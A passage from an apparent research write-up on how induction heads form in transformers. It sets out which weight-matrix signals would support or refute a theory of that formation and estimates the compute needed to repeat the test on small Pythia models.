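If $W_K^2$ kept a consistent signal after $W_O^2$ was reset, the theory's central claim would be wrong for that model. An early signal on $W_K^1$ would count against the theory in Bietti and colleagues' task, where the preceding token does not help without the induction head. In ordinary text it would be ambiguous, since previous-token heads can also help with short-range prediction. If the signals appeared in the predicted order but all three matrices reached their targets together under Adam, the theory would be right about the gradients, but the optimiser would have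 removed the order from the weights. Peak norms ranked in the opposite order, as in the ten-pair example, would not refute the theory.

Repeating the test on text would not take much compute for small models. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four Pythia models with frequent checkpoints, and the induction heads they studied formed within the first 2,000 steps. All their experiments together took about 800 GPU-hours.
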